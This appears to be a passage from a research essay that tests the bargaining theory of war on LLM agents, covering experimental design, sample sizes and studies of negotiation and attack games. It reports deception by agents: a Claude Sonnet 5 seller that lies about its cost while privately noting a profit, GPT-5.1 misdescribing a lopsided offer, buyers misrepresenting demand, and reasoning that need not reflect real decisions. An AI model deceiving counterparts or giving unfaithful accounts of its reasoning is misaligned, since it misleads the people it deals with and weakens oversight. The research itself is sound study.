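Experiments with LLM agents have mostly varied factors other than the causes of conflict. Chupilkin ran 320 games that differed in the number of agents, the time horizon and communication, and left private information and power shifts for later work. Benchmarks that measure how far LLM agents are from an equilibrium do not by themselves identify a cause of conflict. The following design switches each cause on and off, using the numbers from the two earlier worked examples. It is an illustration, not a completed study, and the percentages are predictions from the theory.

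| Cell | What the agents face | Predicted share of games with a fight |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Known costs, steady power | Neither cause is present | 0% |
| 2. Hidden costs | Only B knows its cost, which is high in 60% of games | 40% |
| 3. Hidden costs, verified disclosure | The software shows A B's true cost before A makes its demand | 0% |
| 4. Power shift, unenforced promises | A's chance of winning falls from 0.8 to 0.2, and B can break its promise | 100% |
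| 5. Power shift, enforced promises | The same fall, but the software carries out B's promise | 0% |

Cells 2 and 3 use the one-period screening example. Before each game, the software draws B's cost, which is 0.4 with 60% probability and 0.1 otherwise. A knows these odds, so it should demand 0.9, and every low-cost B should fight. Cells 4 and 5 use the two-period game, where both costs are 0.1 and B makes the offers on both days. Cell 1 needs a version of each game. In the one-period version, A knows B's cost and can demand exactly what B will concede. In the two-period version, A's chance of winning stays at 0.8, and B can keep the peace by giving A 0.8 today and 0.7 tomorrow. Offers should be in hundredths, so that a proposer can add 0.01 when the other side would otherwise be indifferent.

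The first cell has neither hidden costs nor a power shift, so any fights there have other causes, such as faulty arithmetic or a refusal to accept an unequal split. If agents fought in 15% of the one-period games with known costs and in 45% of those with hidden costs, hidden costs would account for about 30 percentage points of the second rate. This subtraction assumes that the other causes are equally strong in both cells, which may be wrong, because a game with hidden costs is also harder to understand. Comparing cell 2 with cell 3, and cell 4 with cell 5, reduces this problem, since the rules within each pair differ by little more than a sentence.

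In cell 3 the software discloses B's cost, because the theory makes no firm prediction if B can choose whether to disclose it. A low-cost B gets 0.4 in peace if it proves its cost, and expects the same 0.4 if it stays silent and fights. In cells 4 and 5, B writes a promise about tomorrow's share, and A reads it before deciding whether to attack. The two cells differ only in whether B can later offer something else. Even a binding promise doesn't guarantee peace, because fighting today is worth 1.5 to A, so A's shares of the two stakes must add up to more than 1.5. If B gave up all of today's stake but promised only 0.3 of tomorrow's, A would still attack.

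For this reason the experimenter should record offers and promises as well as fights. An A that always demands 0.6 will never fight in cell 2. It may seem to have solved the information problem, but it earns 0.6 per game when it could average 0.7. The experimenter can test for this by lowering the share of high-cost opponents from 60% to 20%. A rational A would switch from demanding 0.9 to demanding 0.6, and the fights would stop, whereas an agent that ignores the odds would keep making the same demand.

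A similar test works for power shifts. In cell 4 the fall in A's power is so large that an agent could reach the right answer with a crude rule, such as attacking whenever it expects to become weaker. With smaller falls, some above the threshold of 0.6 and some below it, the agent has to weigh the amounts.

| A's chance tomorrow | Value to A of fighting today | Most that peace can give A | Prediction |
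|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1.50 | 1.10 | A attacks |
| 0.55 | 1.50 | 1.45 | A attacks |
| 0.65 | 1.50 | 1.55 | Peace |
| 0.80 | 1.50 | 1.70 | Peace |

An agent that follows the crude rule will attack at both 0.55 and 0.65, and one that always prefers peace will attack at neither. The experimenter can also change who makes tomorrow's offer. If A makes it, the threshold drops to 0.4, so the war predicted at 0.55 should not happen, even though the balance of power is the same.

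The test is demanding because the right choice may gain A as little as 0.05. The result also depends on B. When A's chance falls to 0.65, B must offer at least 0.95 of today's stake. An agent that thinks an equal split is fair will offer too little, as many of Tingley's students did, and A would then be right to attack. To test A alone, the experimenter can replace B with a program that always gives up all of today's stake.

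### Other explanations for the same behavior

LLMs are trained on a great deal of game theory, quite possibly including Fearon's article. An agent that attacks before its power declines may have compared the payoffs, or it may be repeating the lesson that declining states start preventive wars. In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) gave 14 models the rules of a game that rewards players for choosing the same word, and asked whether the setup resembled any known theory. Most models identified a coordination game and the best move. Barrie and Törnberg doubt that relabeling the game would prevent models from recognizing it, because its structure would remain visible.

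A better remedy is to change the payoffs so that the remembered answer is wrong. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, did this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division of 100 points and the other can refuse it. In the ordinary game, a refusal leaves both with nothing, though people often refuse low offers anyway. In the altered version, refusing was worth 40 points, so a player should refuse anything less. Only one of the 12 models tested set its limit at 40, and it was the only one trained for reasoning. Another, Qwen3-32B, refused offers of up to 30 points but accepted 33 and 37, so its limit was close to the one people use in the ordinary game. All 12 models were small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card, so the result is weak evidence about the strongest agents of late 2026,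 but the method would work on them too.

The threshold test has the same advantage. When A's chance falls from 0.8 to 0.65, the payoffs favor peace even though the textbook lesson about declining powers is to attack. Experimenters can also ask a separate copy of the model whether it recognizes the game. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) recommends searching the major public datasets before the experiment to confirm that they do not contain the game's payoffs and names. Prior knowledge can affect human subjects too. When Tingley repeated the long-future condition with students from a game theory class, those who had already heard a lecture on repeated games made higher first offers.

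The wording of a prompt can matter as much as the payoffs. When Bin Tareaf listed the two actions of a prisoner's dilemma in the opposite order, one model's cooperation rate fell by 58 percentage points. Such changes of form had a significant effect in only 8 of 71 comparisons, but changes of content, such as a moral framing or a different persona, had a significant effect in 56 of 111. Even the instruction to reason step by step, which looks neutral, lowered one model's cooperation rate by 99 points. An experimenter should therefore write several versions of the rules, use every version in every condition and shuffle the order of the options. If a difference between two conditions appears under only one wording, the payoffs alone did not produce it. One version should avoid the word "war", because an LLM may associate a story about war with restraint or with aggression. Quek told players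 that they were national leaders in an international crisis, whereas Tingley gave them no such story.

People in these experiments play for money, but an LLM agent has only the goal in its prompt, which it may interpret loosely. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) told agents to maximize their own net utility over several rounds. If the agents also learned that the game was not zero-sum, they tended to maximize the group's total utility. Two such agents might keep the peace in cell 4 because B does not mind handing over a large share tomorrow. That would not count against the theory, which assumes that agents care only about their own share. The experimenter should state in the prompt whether the other side's points count, and can compare agents told to maximize their own points with agents told to maximize the joint total.

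Attitudes to risk cause a similar ambiguity. In cell 2, A in effect chooses between a certain 0.6 and a gamble that pays 0.9 with 60% probability and 0.4 otherwise. The experimenter can offer the same agent this choice without an opponent. If it takes the certain 0.6 there too, its caution in the bargaining game is probably due to risk aversion. The software can also make war less of a gamble by paying each side its average result, as Quek did by dividing the prize in fixed proportions.

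Some fights will occur because an agent has misunderstood the rules. Tingley's students had to answer every quiz question correctly before they could play. *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (2026) describes an earlier study that questioned LLMs in a similar way. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) left out smaller models, partly because they failed to follow the rules or the required format. A quiz for the design above could ask what A gets by fighting today, who makes tomorrow's offer and whether B can break its promise. The questions should go to a separate copy of the model, since answering them might teach an agent how to play. Results for agents that fail the quiz are also worth reporting, because a firm might deploy one.

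Many experiments use self-play, in which copies of one model play each other. A model that tends to make generous offers meets only generous opponents, so the experiment doesn't show how it would respond to a harsh one. In the first version of Bin Tareaf's altered ultimatum game, seven of nine models never received an offer in the range where their response would show whether they were relying on memory or calculating. Bin Tareaf solved this by making every model respond to a fixed schedule of offers from 10 to 50 points.

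Cross-play, meaning matches between different models, can reverse a result. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026), larger models always cooperated with copies of themselves in a prisoner's dilemma, but every pairing with the smallest model ended in mutual defection. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) found that just telling models they were playing against themselves, rather than another AI agent, significantly changed how much they cooperated. Experimenters should therefore run every pairing in both roles and give all agents the same description of their opponent.

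The reasoning that an agent writes before it acts may not show why it fights. This limits what we can learn from sorting agents' explanations into strategic logics such as preemption, as Chupilkin does. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) warns that written reasoning can be persuasive without reflecting how the model reached its decision. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a study in which reasoning models that had relied on a hint mentioned it less than 20% of the time. So an agent may write that it attacked because of its coming decline when it would have attacked anyway.

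Changing the supposed cause is a more reliable check. *Position* (2026), a paper on training models to be self-consistent, describes a test that changes the factor given as decisive in the reasoning and checks whether the choice changes accordingly. If A attributes its choice to its declining power, the experimenter can run the same game with steady power. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) uses interventions for which the new answer is known in advance. In cell 4, an experimenter could edit A's written reasoning so that its chance tomorrow is 0.7 instead of 0.2, and let the model continue from there. If the reasoning drives the choice, A should now accept a sufficiently generous offer.

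### How many games an experiment needs

Gartzke (1999) argues in *War Is in the Error Term* that even a correct theory of private information leaves the outbreak of any single war partly random. If A knew of some sign that B was likely to fight, it would ask for less, and the sign would no longer predict war. A's demand already reflects everything A knows, so whether war breaks out must depend on something A didn't know, such as whether this particular B has a low cost of fighting. In cell 2, A makes the same demand in every game, and the software's draw determines whether there is a fight.

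Gartzke concludes that the best prediction of which crises will become wars should be right about as often as a coin toss. That claim is too strong. He uses Fearon's $100 game, in which fighting costs A $20, and assumes that B's cost is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and some maximum. According to Gartzke, A's best demand leaves an average opponent indifferent between accepting and fighting, so half of all opponents fight. But if the maximum is $50, that demand is $75 and earns A an average of $52.50, while a demand of $65 earns $54.50 and only 30% of opponents refuse it. A's best demand would lead half of opponents to fight only if fighting cost A nothing. The frequency of war depends on the costs and on A's beliefs, and an experimenter can predict it even though A cannot predict the result of a particular game.

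A single game in cell 2 is little evidence for the theory if it ends in a fight and no evidence against it if it ends peacefully. Gartzke makes the same point about historical case studies and recommends large samples that include crises that ended peacefully. If the true fight rate is 40%, the observed rate in 100 independent games can easily be 30% or 50%, and with 400 games the margin is still about 5 points either way. It takes about 260 independent games in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one Tingley found, 63% against 51%, at the usual 5% significance level.

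Unlike Gartzke's historian, the experimenter has a record of B's true cost. If the theory is right, all the fights in cell 2 will involve low-cost opponents. If agents fight in 40% of games regardless of B's cost, the overall rate will match the prediction, but private information can't explain the fights. Gartzke exempts commitment problems from his argument, and the theory predicts a fight in every cell 4 game. Variation there must come from errors, goals the theory leaves out, or randomness in how LLMs choose words.

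These sample sizes assume independent games. As *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) explains, repeated runs of a model in fresh sessions may be independent draws from that model's behavior, but they share the same parameters and training. Treating them as separate participants makes the sample look larger than it is. The same problem arises on a smaller scale with people. In Tingley's second repetition, 72 students made 396 first-period decisions, and the statistical tests accounted for repeated decisions by the same student.

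*GYROval* (2026) gives the standard correction, the design effect. It is 1 + ρ × (n − 1), where n is the number of runs per model and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same model. Dividing the total number of runs by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent runs. If four models play 100 games each and ρ is 0.2, the design effect is 20.8, so the 400 games carry as much information as about 19 independent ones. Doubling the number of models would double that information, but doubling the games per model would add almost none.

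Comparing each model with itself across cells removes much of this problem, because a model that is always belligerent is belligerent in both cells. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends such paired comparisons when the same test items recur across conditions. If models react differently to the treatment itself, pairing does not help with that, and a claim about LLM agents in general still needs many models. *GYROval* cites a usual minimum of about 50 clusters, which here are models. With 11 to 20 models, a test that should give a false positive 5% of the time gives one 8% to 12% of the time. A firm that wants to know how one model will negotiate needs to test only that model, with many games and varied prompts, but would have to repeat the experiment after switching to another.

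## What LLM agents do with private information

Private information does harm because neither side can just tell the truth and be believed. The screening example showed why A would ignore anything B said about its cost of fighting, and B would ignore A's claims about its strength for the same reason. Suppose A's chance of winning is either 0.5 or 0.7, only A knows which, and a war costs each side 0.1. Fighting is then worth 0.4 to a weak A and 0.6 to a strong one. If B believed whatever A said and offered just enough to avoid a fight, a weak A could raise its share from 0.4 to 0.6 by claiming to be strong. B therefore has no reason to believe the claim, even when it is true.

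Traders are tempted to lie for the same reason as states, but about different things. A seller gains by overstating what the goods cost it, a buyer by understating what they are worth to it, and a state by understating what it would lose in a war. Each lie makes the liar seem more willing to reject a deal than it is.

Proving an advantage is more convincing than claiming it, but the proof can remove the advantage. If a strong A's extra 0.2 chance of winning comes from a plan of attack that B does not expect, showing B the plan lets B prepare, and A's chance falls back to 0.5. A firm that opens its books to prove its costs has a milder version of this problem, because the other side can use the figures in their next negotiation. Disclosure would be safer if the other side could first commit not to exploit the information, but that requires a way to make the commitment binding.

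### What no trading procedure can guarantee

In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved a limit on any procedure that might replace direct conversation, such as a platform that collects sealed bids and sets a price. Their theorem applies when a buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation of an item and neither can be sure that the buyer values it more. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* states that no mechanism can be fully efficient if it is also incentive-compatible, individually rational and budget-balanced. This means that no procedure completes every trade that would benefit both sides unless it forces someone to take part at an expected loss or receives money from outside. The theorem covers ordinary haggling as well as formal auctions, even when the parties can lie.

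A procedure that asks both sides for the truth shows why. Suppose the buyer values the item at 100 and it costs the seller 60. To give the buyer no reason to understate its value, the procedure must charge it the lowest value at which the trade would still go ahead, which is 60. To give the seller no reason to overstate its cost, the procedure must pay it the highest cost at which the trade would still go ahead, which is 100, leaving a shortfall of 40. If costs and values come from the same range, an entrance fee can't cover the shortfall, because a seller with the highest possible cost expects no gain from trading and would not pay to enter.

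If cost and value are each equally likely to fall anywhere between 20 and 100, even the best procedure that pays for itself completes only trades with a gain of at least 20 and captures about 84% of the possible gains. Greater intelligence does not raise this limit, because the theorem already assumes that both sides reason perfectly.

The theorem does not apply when everyone knows that a deal is possible at some fixed price. For example, if the buyer's value is known to be above 80 and the seller's cost below 70, a price of 75 suits them both whatever the exact numbers are. The theorem is also of little use for predicting what LLM agents will do, because they may be more honest, more generous, or worse at bargaining than it assumes.

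### Slow agreement in a supply chain

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba in a game with a known equilibrium. A seller makes a product for $30 a unit, and a buyer resells it for $60. Average demand is either 80 units or 40. Only the buyer knows which, and the seller considers both equally likely. They take turns proposing a quantity and a total payment for up to ten rounds, and neither earns anything if they fail to agree. A buyer with high demand has a reason to pretend demand is low, because the seller would then expect less money.

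Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations, and their main comparison with theory uses the 2,160 in which each model played against a copy of itself. The agents agreed in 98.9% of these and captured 95.4% of the possible surplus, not counting losses from delay. But they took 2.98 rounds on average, against 1.25 in equilibrium. When a rational buyer moves first, its offer reveals its demand and the seller accepts at once. When a rational seller moves first, only a high-demand buyer accepts the offer, while a low-demand buyer makes a counteroffer that the seller accepts in the second round.

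The prompts gave each side a discount factor, the fraction of a deal's value that survives each further round. By this measure, the agents lost between 21% and 34% of the possible surplus to delay, depending on the factors. This loss exists only because the prompts define it. A round between LLMs takes seconds, so Liang and Xu call the discounting a stress test. Without discounting, the agents took longer, averaging 4.02 rounds versus 3.39 in comparable games with it.

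The comparison with equilibrium suggests that private information explains little of the delay. The equilibrium benchmark of 1.25 rounds already accounts for the seller not knowing the buyer's demand. Two rational agents with the same private information would have kept 96.4% of the surplus after discounting, while the LLM agents kept 66.2%. Buyers who moved first also revealed their demand in their opening offers, asking for 77.8 units on average if it was high and 41.6 if it was low. These negotiations still took 2.97 rounds, about the same as those that sellers opened. The two sides spent the extra time haggling over the price. Liang and Xu did not run a version of the game in which both sides knew the demand, which would have tested the effect of private information directly.

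Buyers misrepresented their demand in a minority of turns. Liang and Xu had another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, classify each buyer's messages and private reasoning. By its labels, high-demand buyers posed as low-demand ones in 13.8% of their turns on average, and low-demand buyers did the reverse in 1.3%. In theory, impatient buyers should pretend more, because a seller can extract more from them once it knows their demand is high. But the rate fell from 17.8% when both sides were patient to 9.2% when the buyer was very impatient. The exact rates are uncertain because they rest on one language model's labels. More capable models pretended more often, in 11.1% of turns for the flagship models and 4.5% for the weakest group, so future agents may mislead more.

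In equilibrium, a low-demand buyer signals its demand without words by ordering slightly less than the ideal 40 units, a sacrifice just large enough that a high-demand buyer would not copy it. The LLM buyers with low demand ordered 41 units on average, so they do not seem to have discovered this signal.

The weaker models made the more basic mistake of accepting contracts that would lose them money, which the prompts told them never to do. In the weakest group, one side did so in 19.2% of agreements, compared with 0.6% for mid-tier models and zero for the flagships. Two older models without a reasoning mode accounted for most of these cases, GPT-4o-mini with 36.2% and Qwen2.5-14B with 20.0%. One low-demand buyer offered $2,400 for 40 units that would bring in about $2,161, and described the result as a small profit. The buyer had all the information it needed but got the arithmetic wrong.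 In the bargaining model, this would correspond to a side accepting a share worth less to it than fighting, which would keep the peace but leave its principal worse off.

### Patience as a claim the other side believes

The discount factors also affected who got the larger share. Buyers took 71% of the surplus when their factor was 0.9 and the seller's was 0.4, and 40% when the factors were swapped. This is the direction the theory predicts, but the equilibrium shares are far more extreme, at about 91% and 13%. All the factors in the main design together explained only about 15% of the variation in shares, and patience accounted for 90% of that explained variation.

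A firm can give its agent a prompt with a discount factor that differs from the firm's true one, where a higher factor means more patience. Liang and Xu looked for the most profitable setting among 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4. When the firm's true factor was 0.9, all nine models did best as sellers with the true value in the prompt. As buyers, five of the nine earned more when the prompt made them less patient than the firm, partly because some of them then reached agreement more often or sooner. When the true factor was 0.7, seven of the nine did best as sellers with 0.9 in the prompt.

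The apparent bluff in that last result succeeded easily because the prompts gave both agents both discount factors as facts, so the other side never had to judge whether the seller was really that patient. In an ordinary negotiation, the seller would have to claim to be patient, and any seller could make that claim. Prompting an agent to be patient might still change how it acts, for instance by making it hold out longer, which is harder to fake than a claim of patience. Liang and Xu left the case where patience is undisclosed for later work.

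### When agents can see each other's numbers

The most direct evidence on private information comes from *Who Should Know What?*, in which Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues changed what agents knew and kept everything else the same. They tested ten models, each against copies of itself, in three kinds of market. In the simplest, a buyer and a seller bargained over one item, with the seller's cost and the buyer's value both between 20 and 100. At the lowest level of disclosure, each agent knew only its own cost or value. At the middle level, it also learned that some price would benefit both. At the highest level, it saw both numbers.

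Full disclosure often prevented impasses, as the bargaining model predicts. When the two sides could exchange four messages, GPT-5.1 agents agreed in 70% of negotiations at the middle level of information and 93.3% with full information. With six messages, the agreement rate between Grok 4.7 agents rose from 80% to 100%.

Yet the overall scores of both LLMs fell, because Erdogan and colleagues also scored how evenly the agents divided the gain. If the item costs the seller 60 and is worth 100 to the buyer, a price of 80 scores 1, 90 scores 0.75, 98 scores about 0.19, and an impasse scores 0. Among the Grok 4.7 agents that reached agreement, the average score fell from 0.89 to 0.17. In the bargaining model, a lopsided deal is not a failure, because it wastes none of the gain.

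The theory predicts such one-sided deals in this game. The agent that starts can also make the last offer, and delay carries no penalty, so with full information it can demand nearly the whole gain. With only one offer and one reply, GPT-5.1 sellers took 97.3% of the gain when they made the offer and 0.4% when they replied. Grok 4.7 sellers still took 98.7% in the six-message games they opened. Most of the other models moved toward an equal split when they had more messages, so the opening agent took less than the theory predicts.

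The effect of full information also depended on how much more the item was worth to the buyer than to the seller. Erdogan and colleagues paired four of the models with one another. When the difference was at most 15, full information raised every pairing's score, by 7.7 to 77.7 points out of 100. An agent that has to guess can easily miss such a narrow range of acceptable prices. When the difference was above 35, full information lowered the score of every pairing that included GPT-5.1.

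In the other two markets, more information could lead agents to waste part of the gain itself. At the middle level of disclosure in these markets, agents learned only rankings, such as which of two goods the other side preferred, and at the highest level they learned exact values.

| Market and model | Share of possible gains with rankings | Share of possible gains with exact values |
|---|---|---|
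| Barter, GPT-6 Sol | 97.7% | 90.8% |
| Barter, GPT-5.1 | 97.2% | 88.4% |
| Barter, GPT-6 Luna | 68.9% | 79.0% |
| Barter, Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1% | 85.6% |
| Auction, GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Auction, Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |
| Auction, Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Auction, Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |

The barter market has no money, so an agent can increase its share of the gains only by giving up fewer goods, even if the other side values those goods more. In one market that fits the experiment's design, A has five spare units of X, which it values at 5 each, and wants Y, which it values at 95. B has five spare units of Y, which it values at 45 each, and values X at 55. If they swap all five units each way, A gains 450 and B gains 50. If B instead gives one unit of Y for all five of X, A still gains 70 and has a reason to accept, while B gains 230 and the total gain falls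 from 500 to 300. B can't tell from A's ranking of the goods whether A would accept such a trade, because that depends on how strongly A prefers Y.

Exact values led several models to make more counteroffers of this kind. In the markets that gave B the better opportunity, GPT-6 Sol's average rose from 0.63 to 1.50 such counteroffers per negotiation. B's gain increased by 11.1% of the possible total, and A's fell by 22.5%. With rankings alone, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 missed more than a quarter of the possible gains, so they had more room to improve. Exact values led Claude Sonnet 5 to make better proposals and left both sides better off. Exact values also helped nine of the ten models in markets with ten goods, where good trades are harder to find.

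In the auction, three buyers and three sellers each submitted one price simultaneously, without discussion. A buyer and a seller traded only if the bid was at least as high as the asking price. Suppose an item is worth 90 to a buyer and costs a seller 40. A seller who doesn't know the buyer's value risks losing the sale by asking for much more than 40. If both know the other's figure, the seller may ask for 75 and the buyer may bid 55, and then they don't trade. When agents saw the other side's exact values, sellers run by all ten models asked for more above their costs, and buyers run by nine of the ten bid further below their values.

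This failure resembles a war because both sides lose a deal they would have preferred. But private information cannot be the reason when every agent knows every number. Any price from 40 to 90 would be an equilibrium if both sides submitted it, so the agents cannot work out which price to choose from the numbers alone, and they get only one try in the auction.

### False claims about costs

The conversations in the bargaining game also contain the kind of lie the theory predicts. In one, a Claude Sonnet 5 seller with a cost of 22.4 faced a GPT-5.1 buyer that valued the item at 26.6. Neither knew the other's number. The buyer offered 23.3, then 25, then 26, and each time the seller replied that the offer was below its cost. After the second offer, the seller wrote in its private explanation that 25 would bring a profit of 2.6 but that it should push for more. The buyer, which could not see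 this, concluded that the seller's cost was probably somewhat above 25.

Up to that point the lie may have helped the seller, since the buyer kept raising its offer. The seller could have accepted 26 in the last message and gained 3.6. Instead it repeated the lie that 26 was below its cost and rejected the offer, so both sides got nothing. A rational liar would have accepted once the buyer could make no further offers. Private information gave the seller a reason to lie, but it doesn't explain why the seller turned down a profit.

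Erdogan and colleagues give this as a single example. They do not say how common such claims were, and they caution that it does not establish an intent to deceive. Other claims failed because the listener checked them. In a barter game with full information, a GPT-5.1 agent called a counteroffer "more balanced" although the offer raised the agent's own share from 26.7% to 93.3%. The other side objected, and they reached a more equal deal. In another game, GPT-5.1 claimed that no beneficial trade existed, but a Gemini agent challenged the claim and secured the best trade possible.

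Some errors had nothing to do with the other side. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to accept a loss-making price in 13 of its 270 bargaining games, and in 11 of those games it recommended rejecting the price in its written explanation. Recent models can therefore still make the mistakes that Liang and Xu found in older ones. However, Erdogan and colleagues ran every model at low reasoning effort, which may have made such mistakes more likely.

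### Hard bargaining and the price of refusal

In the training experiments in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, agents with the same information failed to reach deals at different rates, so private information alone does not determine how often negotiations fail. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues had buyers and sellers with hidden price limits bargain over consumer goods for up to ten rounds. They first trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, to imitate negotiations between copies of DeepSeek-R1. They then trained the models against GPT-4.1 with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results.

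When selling to GPT-4.1, the larger model closed 97.3% of the possible deals before training, 49.3% after imitation and 99.0% after reinforcement learning. Neither side knew more about the other at any stage, but the seller changed how long it held out. Imitation raised the trained sellers' share of the gain from less than half to between about 51% and 68%, but even at 68%, a seller that closes only half of its deals averages about 34% of the possible gain. The untrained seller averaged about 38%, because it took 39.4% of nearly every deal. So this seller had learned to refuse too much, whereas A's gamble in the screening example was profitable.

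Reinforcement learning brought the share back to 40.2% and the average to almost 40%. Bergemann and colleagues attribute the change to the reward, which was zero for walking away and positive for a profitable deal. The reward was also zero, rather than negative, for a deal at a loss, which made the smaller model more willing to accept one. When it sold to GPT-4.1 and no price could benefit both sides, it accepted a loss in 4.0% of cases before training, 0.5% after imitation and 4.0% again after reinforcement learning.

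Hard bargaining does not have to cause more failed negotiations. Bergemann and colleagues also ran a tournament of 15,000 negotiations among five models released in 2025. OpenAI's o3 took the largest share of the gain as both buyer and seller, and also closed the most deals. As a seller, it opened at about three times its cost, compared with about twice for the others, and then conceded fastest. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest as a buyer, and ended with the smallest share and the fewest deals of any buyer. Opening high and then conceding is a form of screening, since a buyer who would pay a lot may accept early and the seller can still lower the price for others. It also put pressure on weaker opponents. When no beneficial deal existed, GPT-4.1 sellers facing o3 still agreed to sell at a loss 11.5% of the time.

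*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared LLM agents with people and with Bayesian agents built for the task. In groups of three, 216 people traded colored chips over nine turns. Each player had private values for most of the colors and earned the value that trading added to their chips. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro then played the same games, as did the Bayesian agents. The Bayesian agents are programs that assign probabilities to the other players' values, update those probabilities after every acceptance or refusal, and propose the trade with the highest expected gain.

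The Bayesian agents made the largest total gains, reaching 74% of the theoretical maximum in the simplest version, but the other players refused many of their offers. People tended to propose trading equal numbers of chips, which looks fair but ignores what the chips are worth to each player. The LLM agents made cautious offers that the others usually accepted. They sometimes gave up to five chips for one, and many of their proposals would have lost them money. GPT-4o still earned about as much as people, and Gemini 1.5 Pro earned less.

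Both models are long out of date, and the players could not write messages to each other, so the result gives little evidence of how current agents would do. It is useful mainly for the comparison with the Bayesian agents, which came closest to the rational players of the theory and had more offers refused than the agents that bargained less well. An agent whose offers are seldom refused may only be asking for too little, like an A that always makes the safe demand in the screening example.

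### From failed trades to fights

Private information explains some of the failures in these experiments, and probably most of those in one-item bargaining where the possible gain was small. Giving GPT-5.1 and Grok 4.7 the other side's number removed most or all of their impasses. Private information does not explain the auction failures, which became worse with full information, or the collapse in deals after imitation training. It also does not explain most of the delay in the supply chain, where rational agents with the same information would have settled much sooner. In most of these cases, the obstacle was how the agents used what they knew.

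In the experiments, refusing an offer never started a fight, and much of what the agents did depended on that. Liang and Xu's agents averaged 2.98 rounds, so they refused about two offers for every deal they made. If the first refusal had started a war, only the deals from the first round would have been peaceful. The agents might have made more careful offers under such a rule, but these data can't show whether they would. A seller that opens at three times its cost counts on coming down later. The Bayesian agents could also risk aggressive offers, because a refusal used up one of their nine turns.

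In the games closest to the screening example, those with one offer and one reply, the replying GPT-5.1 agents accepted offers that gave them almost nothing rather than refuse and get nothing. But a trader who refuses is certain to get zero, whereas a side that refuses in the bargaining model gets a gamble with a positive value, less the cost of fighting. An agent has to work out that value before it can tell whether an offer is good enough. The loss-making contracts suggest that weaker models would often get it wrong, and might then reject acceptable offers and fight, as well as accept bad ones.

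The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem applies only partly to the bargaining model. The theorem depends on uncertainty about whether any beneficial deal exists, but in the model one always does, because fighting is costly. If the sides have even odds and are uncertain only about each other's costs, both prefer an equal split to war whatever those costs are. A rule that imposed this split would prevent every fight. The fights in the screening example occur because A may make its own demand, and a demand that risks war can earn it more than half.

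Uncertainty about strength is more dangerous. Suppose each side is equally likely to be strong or weak, and each knows only its own strength. Equally matched sides each win half the time, and a strong side beats a weak one 80% of the time. A strong side expects to win 65% of the time, so if war costs each side 0.1, it needs an expected share of at least 0.55 to keep the peace. Under a procedure that never led to war, a weak side could claim to be strong without risk, so both types would have to expect the same share. A and B would each need at least 0.55, which adds up to more than the whole. At these costs, even agents that bargained perfectly would sometimes fight unless they could prove their strength. If war cost each side 0.2, a strong side would need only 0.45, and an equal split would keep the peace without proof.

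## What LLM agents do when promises cannot be enforced

Private information plays almost no part in Chupilkin's attack game. Both agents know the rules and the ranking of outcomes, and neither has secret knowledge of its own strength or of what it would lose by fighting. Each prefers mutual restraint to mutual attack, but neither can commit itself to restraint. Such secrets therefore can't explain an attack, although each agent may still be unsure what the other will do.

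### Attack or wait

In the basic version, two copies of the same model choose simultaneously in each round whether to attack. The game ends when either attacks or after ten rounds, but the agents don't know how many rounds there are. Three variants each make one change: adding a third agent, telling the agents that there are exactly ten rounds, or letting them send public messages. Chupilkin ran every version 20 times with each of four models: GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini. The paper doesn't give version numbers for Sonnet or Gemini.

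The table shows the share of games that ended in an attack. The rates for single models are calculated from the pooled results with one model left out.

| Model | Basic version | Three agents | Known last round | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Gemini | 90% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75% | 95% | 100% | 30% |
| Sonnet | 0% | 30% | 100% | 0% |
| All four | 65% | 81.3% | 100% | 42.5% |

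GPT-5 and Sonnet behaved in nearly opposite ways in the basic version. Some of the difference may come from how they read the rules rather than how far they trusted the other agent. The prompt ranks the outcomes of a round but leaves unclear whether they add up over time. If only the final outcome counts, attacking is better whatever the other agent does, but if every peaceful round brings a benefit, a long peace can be worth more than one successful attack. GPT-5 wrote about avoiding the worst outcome, while Sonnet wrote that an attack would sacrifice "an ongoing stream of second-best outcomes".

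Most wars began in the first round. This was true of 51 of the 52 wars in the basic version, 59 of the 65 among three agents, and 60 of the 80 when the agents knew which round would be last.

Game theory predicts this early collapse. Both agents should attack in round ten, because no later round can reward restraint. Restraint in round nine would then go unrewarded too, so they should also attack in round nine, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. In games between two agents, Sonnet never attacked when the end was unknown and always ended up in a war when it was known, so its restraint there depended on not knowing the last round. Both copies would have gained by binding themselves to ten peaceful rounds, but they had no way to do so. The agents may have recalled the game-theory argument rather than worked it out, because it is common in textbooks. Gemini wrote in its private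 reasoning that it would use backward induction, the textbook name for this method.

Adding a third agent raises the war rate partly because there is one more agent that might attack. If the two copies of GPT-5 Mini decide independently, a war rate of 75% means that each attacks half the time. Three such agents would go to war 87.5% of the time, even if none of them became more aggressive. The same calculation for all four models gives an average war rate of about 71%, so the extra agent accounts for roughly 6 points of the 16-point rise. Most of the remaining rise comes from Sonnet, which always kept the peace in the basic version but fought in 30% of the games among three agents.

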